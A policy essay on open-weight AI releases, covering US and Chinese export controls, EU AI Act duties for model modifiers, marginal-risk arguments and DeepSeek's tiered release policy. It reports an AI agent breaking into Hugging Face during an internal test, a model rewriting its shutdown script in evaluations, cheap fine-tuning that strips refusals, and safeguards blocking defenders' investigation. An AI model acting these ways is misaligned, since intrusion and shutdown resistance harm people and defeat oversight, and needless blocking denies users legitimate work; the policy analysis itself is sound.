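*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published in the American law and policy journal Just Security, argues that controls on open models could be evaded and would also hurt the country that imposed them. To keep a model from certain foreigners, a developer would have to check everyone who downloads it, and the model would then no longer be open. The excluded foreigners could still steal a copy or get one through a middleman, as buyers of restricted chips already do. Americans who wanted to misuse the model would pass the check. The controls would probably also hold back innovation at home, since open models make it easy to build on other people's work. When the article was published, developers around the world had already built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series.

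Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* adds that broad controls may push work into countries with looser rules. Governments would then know less about where models are going.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that trying to deny technology to China speeds up the competition. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In 2026, their share among the top models was about 61%. This shows that many developers are willing to switch, but OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so its figures may not reflect what large companies with long contracts do. The figures also don't show that export controls caused the change, since low prices and better models would have won customers anyway.

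The evidence on chip controls is also hard to interpret. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that they limit the computing power of Chinese companies but did not stop DeepSeek from making highly competitive models. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with more chips. In August 2026, another article in Just Security accepted that export controls may delay rivals but argued that they can no longer decide who leads in AI. FDD also mainly promises delay. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a delay of uncertain length is worth the lost business and goodwill.

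*Export Controls on Open-Source Models* proposed examining each model's dangers and choosing a suitable form of release. The most dangerous models, such as one that could help design biological weapons, might go only to vetted researchers. This approach has the advantage of applying before publication, and it would also protect against domestic misuse. But a single country can impose it only on its own developers.

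### China's draft rules

China's developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese law may affect their spread more than American law does. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026), Webster pointed out that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, but had let them publish Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. He inferred that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, customers and talent. Webster thought the government could change its mind if hacking threatened Chinese interests, but that it had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

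Two months later the government proposed rules that could serve either purpose. Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026 by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

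China's proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26 (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The bans cover technology for generating malicious code with AI. They also cover large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive information, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Exporters of AI tools that help find security holes would need a licence.

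Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the threshold for large models in general is 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is above it, with 2.8 trillion in total, while Kimi K2.6 has only a trillion. At 4 bits per weight, a model at the threshold takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 H100s, so the rule would apply to the models that are already hardest for a private person to run. Parameter count is easy to check, but a smaller model can be better at a particular dangerous task, and a company could deliberately stay just under the limit.

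The ministry's explanations, which Wallstreetcn reprints, distinguish between several ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app, a website or an API | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
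| Installs the model on other computers abroad | Licence |
| Publishes new weights | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the rules |

The American directive treated access to a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft does not restrict such access, because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and access to a hosted model does not move it.

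A company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but approval is close to automatic if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, including that bank. This would make little sense if the aim were to keep large models in China. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes the ministry as wanting both to keep AI safe and controllable and to encourage open source, the same balance Webster had described.

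The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports they have begun but not finished. This applies if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. On the form, they state who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination country, its purpose and its value. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

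A form with a field for the recipient suits a sale better than a public download, which has no single recipient. But open releases do seem to go through the registration system. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to Chinese state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. That was six days after the system's announcement, so registration was no great obstacle for either company.

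Some fear that the rules will make it harder for Chinese companies to offer their models abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents them as part of the competition with Washington. The ministry calls the revision routine, denies that it is aimed at any country, and expects the vast majority of AI technology to remain free to export. Judging by the text alone, the ministry's account of the immediate effect is more convincing. The larger change is that officials would learn of big releases in advance. A change of policy can turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one, and the government could then refuse permission while the developer still held the only copy. Models published before that point, including Kimi K3, would stay available.

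### The EU's rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on a model's *provider* rather than restricting where the model can go. A provider is whoever develops a model and makes it available in the EU, whether paid or free. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they made each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

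Providers of open models don't have to do the first two if the weights and the main technical details are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this strictly. They exclude licences that require companies with very many users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do.

The exemption also ends when a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. For an open-weight model, most of this work is useful only before release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

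Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original.

A modifier who can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider ordinarily has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the model has systemic risk, the heavier duties apply as well.

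The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares this threshold with several possible modifications.

| Change | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Merging it with another variant | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | one ten-trillionth |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/500,000 |
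| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1/500 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | all of it |

At the prices used earlier, reaching the threshold would cost roughly $4 million to $9 million. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach it at first.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much new material the modifier added, and so of how much there is to document, but it is a very poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning that cost less than $0.20 undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, yet it used far too little computation to make anyone a provider under these rules.

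A much lower threshold would not solve this, because an anonymous person who uploads a model without safeguards would ignore it. It would also create paperwork for every hospital that adapts a model to radiology and every student who publishes an adapter. The Act can deal with small harmful changes only indirectly, through the original developer. A company that has to assess systemic risk before it publishes weights can test the model with its safeguards fine-tuned away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use the result to decide whether to publish.

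## Whether easy spread is a reason to withhold weights

A mistaken release can't be undone because the weights are so easy to copy, but this doesn't show that any given release is a mistake. People who want developers to withhold the weights of strong models therefore need a further argument, usually one about making irreversible decisions under uncertainty.

### The argument from irreversibility

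The argument has four steps:

1. A developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.
2. When the developer has to decide, nobody knows how much harm the model could do.
3. Waiting would supply some of the missing knowledge.
4. The harm that waiting might prevent matters more than the benefits it delays.

Therefore the developer should wait. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond the Binary*. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and they want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It reassures them little that no catastrophe has happened so far, because people may learn that a model was dangerous only after someone has misused it.

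An example with invented numbers shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that publishing a model now brings benefits worth 100, and publishing it in a year brings benefits worth 80. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case its release also does harm worth 1,000. On average, publishing now is worth

100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

If a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer would publish only a safe one, and waiting would be worth

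0.95 × 80 = 76.

Waiting is better in this example even though the model is probably safe. If the chance of danger is 1%, publishing now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 79, so the developer should publish. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 2.2%. The fact that publishing can't be undone is a reason to wait, but the benefit of publishing sooner outweighs it when the risk is small enough.

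The first two steps are well supported. Nobody can recall a popular model, and tests before release give only a minimum estimate of what people can make it do. Keeping a model closed isn't perfectly reversible either, because someone may steal the weights, and outsiders never get back the research time they lost.

The third step is weaker. If the year of testing caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth 53 in the example, barely more than publishing at once. A developer that withholds the weights and does nothing else learns even less. It can learn more by offering a hosted version and watching how people try to misuse it, though some flaws may emerge only when outside researchers have the weights.

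Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which requires an estimate of how much harm the release would add.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics of open weights should measure marginal risk, meaning only the risk that a new release adds to what existing tools already pose. Someone who wants to write a fraudulent email, for instance, can already use a hosted chatbot, an older open-weight model or an example found with a search engine.

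Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who calls a release dangerous to explain six things: who would do what with the model, how much of that harm happens already, which defences exist, what evidence shows that open models add to the harm, how easily people could defend against the added harm, and what assumptions they are making. When they checked earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to determine how much open models add to the risk. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

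How much publishing Kimi K3's weights added depends on what counts as already available. K3 and Claude Fable 5 had nearly the same score on a test of command-line work, so publishing the weights added little if Fable 5's abilities count. But Anthropic can watch how customers use Fable 5 and block them, so those abilities aren't fully available to a criminal.

Clark (2026) made a similar point in *Import AI 465*, shortly before K3's weights came out. He wrote that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume that a few companies host the models and that someone can intervene on them, and that releasing a model as strong as K3 would end that situation. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and sells only hosted models, but he also expected the release to do a great deal of good.

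The NTIA used the marginal-risk test in its July 2024 report to the White House. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act. That was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, but monitoring can only inform decisions about future releases.

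### How small steps add up

A developer that compares each new model only with the best existing one can end up approving a long series of releases that nobody would have approved all at once. Suppose it publishes any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, compared with the models already public. If each new model adds half a point, every release passes, and after ten releases the chance has risen by 5 points. If the developer had instead compared each model with the situation before the first release, it would have stopped at the third, which would have brought the total increase to 1.5 points.

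Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can compound in this way. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers regularly review the combined trend, as well as each release.

A good reply to this objection is that if nine such models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents only half a point of risk, however alarming the total is. A developer can correctly use marginal risk to judge what its own decision would change, but it is a poor guide for a government or an industry choosing a rule for all releases, because such a rule determines whether the whole series is released.

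Comparing every model with the situation in a fixed year, such as 2023, would avoid the moving baseline but ignore improvements in defence. Software companies can use new models to find and repair flaws, so a level of hacking ability that is dangerous today may be fairly harmless in three years. Tse and colleagues suggest comparing the danger with society's *resilience*, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from its abilities, the people who could misuse them and the settings they could use it in is more than society can absorb. This is the right comparison, but nobody has a unit for resilience, so the result depends on the judgement of whoever applies the test.

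### What open weights are good for

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing them may outweigh the added risk, and there are concrete examples of several of these benefits.

Public weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Anyone could investigate Nex-AGI's complaint about the model that Rio de Janeiro had presented as its own, because the weights of all the models involved were public. Safety researchers need weights too. Rosati and colleagues were able to dispute the findings of *Deep Ignorance* by running new attacks on the same models. Research into how a model works internally is often impossible with only chat access.

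The best example of open weights helping defenders is from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company described a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions (Forlini, 2026). Its staff first asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on their own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 logged events. Because they ran the model locally, they didn't have to send the stolen login details in those logs outside the company. In a statement that Willison quotes, Hugging Face complained that safeguards had hindered its team's investigation of an attacker whom no usage policy had restrained.

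Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Keeping those models' weights closed had not prevented the damage, and a different model with open weights helped with the response. This is only one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. OpenAI also added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access, so hosted models can help defenders too. However, ORF Middle East, a research organisation, objects that nobody compiling a list of approved defenders can know whom attackers will target next.

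Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. The US order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 could not have cut off people with their own copies of a model. Speakers of a small language can also adapt an open model to their language, even if a large provider would never do it for them.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July, emphasises this last group of benefits most. It argues that open weights increase competition, spare small companies the cost of training, and let customers keep control of their data. It concedes that open weights have "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but points out that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including many that sell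 chips, hosting or software for open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed within days, while Anthropic did not.

The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which many people examine and improve. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works well when a company can withdraw its product, but by the time someone demonstrates harm from open weights, other people already have copies that the company can't withdraw.

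The benefits are no easier to measure than the risks. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on figures for related things, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Any estimate of the 100 or the 1,000 in the earlier example is therefore a guess.

### Between publishing and withholding

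A developer can also widen access gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through a hosted service, and published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues describe the release in a framework that Z.AI staff helped write, so this is the company's own account.

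*Staged release* strengthens the argument's third and fourth steps, because the developer learns from real use and customers get many of the benefits while they wait for the weights. It doesn't help if the developer has already decided to publish the weights no matter what happens. The developer can reverse the early stages only while the weights stay on its own computers. Tse and colleagues list downloads for approved users as an option, but Meta shared LLaMA that way, and it leaked within about a week.

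Before the last stage, the developer has to test what the model can do after users have removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary for open-weight releases. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a test of the safeguarded version misses more as models grow. They also advise setting a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

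Another compromise is to publish a version made deliberately worse at the dangerous task. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). They will have to do this without making the models much worse at programming, and in a way that a little fine-tuning doesn't reverse.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

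On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on large-scale risks, which explained for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. The next day 观察者网, a Chinese news site, noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It is unclear why it disappeared or whether the policy is in force. Users had already saved copies, so the document's contents are still known.

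The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the *frontier*, the most capable models of any kind. It then uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
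|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

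A *red line* marks an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product development. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the staff who test models must be independent of those who manage releases.

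DeepSeek approves the hosted and downloadable versions of a model separately, because the filters on its own service don't come with the weights. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. If the acceptable limit were 20%, only the hosted version would pass.

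To see how the tiers work, imagine that DeepSeek has a new model and scores its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. (The scores are invented, and the real policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits.)

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 83 | 66 | 81 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 52 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
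| Manipulation | 60 | 60 | 68 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 41 | 44 | 57 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies each area separately. The new model's hacking score puts it in L3 for hacking, although its overall average of 59, against 57 for the open-weight models and 69 for the frontier, would put it in L2. DeepSeek could still offer the hosted version if its filters reduced the risk enough. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the model stays well short of the red line for cyberattacks even without those filters. If it couldn't, it would keep the weights closed, even if the model was harmless in chemistry.

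DeepSeek's test without filters is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. It removes the safeguards around the model but leaves the refusals trained into the weights, which OpenAI's test also removed. A DeepSeek model could pass because it refuses dangerous requests, and someone could then fine-tune the refusals away. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with profit.

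The tiers partly solve the problem of small steps adding up. An L1 model is weaker than one that is already public, so releasing it can't raise the highest level available. Only L2 and L3 models can raise it, and DeepSeek has to compare those with a red line that stays fixed when somebody publishes a new model, whereas the baseline in a purely marginal test would move.

The tiers still have two gaps. If another company published a model with a hacking score of 85, DeepSeek's unchanged model would drop from L3 to L1 for hacking and no longer need a red-line analysis in that area, even if both models were past the red line. The tiers also measure how capable a model is, not how many people can run it. A model slightly weaker than Kimi K3 that fits on a gaming card would be L1, but it would give far more people nearly the same ability. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek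 records a model's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as its marginal one. This could close both gaps if a high cumulative figure were enough to stop a release, but the known rules for L1 include no such condition.

### When a rival publishes anyway

If a rival releases an equally capable model, a developer that withholds its own loses customers and influence and prevents almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. In effect, the least cautious developer decides whether such a model becomes available. If five developers have one and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%.

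Meta had been the best-known publisher of open weights for years when it released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The supply of open models continued without much disruption, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Within the next four months, Moonshot published K3 and Z.AI published GLM-5.2.

A policy like DeepSeek's relaxes when a rival publishes. That is sensible for DeepSeek, but if every careful company had the same policy, a single careless one could lower the requirements for all of them. The careful companies would never be the first to release a new level of ability, but they would quickly make it cheaper and easier to get.

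"Someone else will do it" is also a prediction that can be wrong, and it becomes true if every developer acts on it. It is most plausible for a model that only matches existing open ones. If a model is far ahead of them, rivals may need months to match it, so withholding the weights delays the spread of its abilities. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so the delay may be short. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the help of the hosted model, but only if the developer gives them access soon enough.

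Longer delays require restraint by many developers at once. Under its draft export rules, China's government alone could hold back most of the leading open-weight developers, though it currently promises to approve their releases automatically. Restraint in one country may move the releases to another. ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions have already done this, leaving Chinese companies in the lead on open weights.
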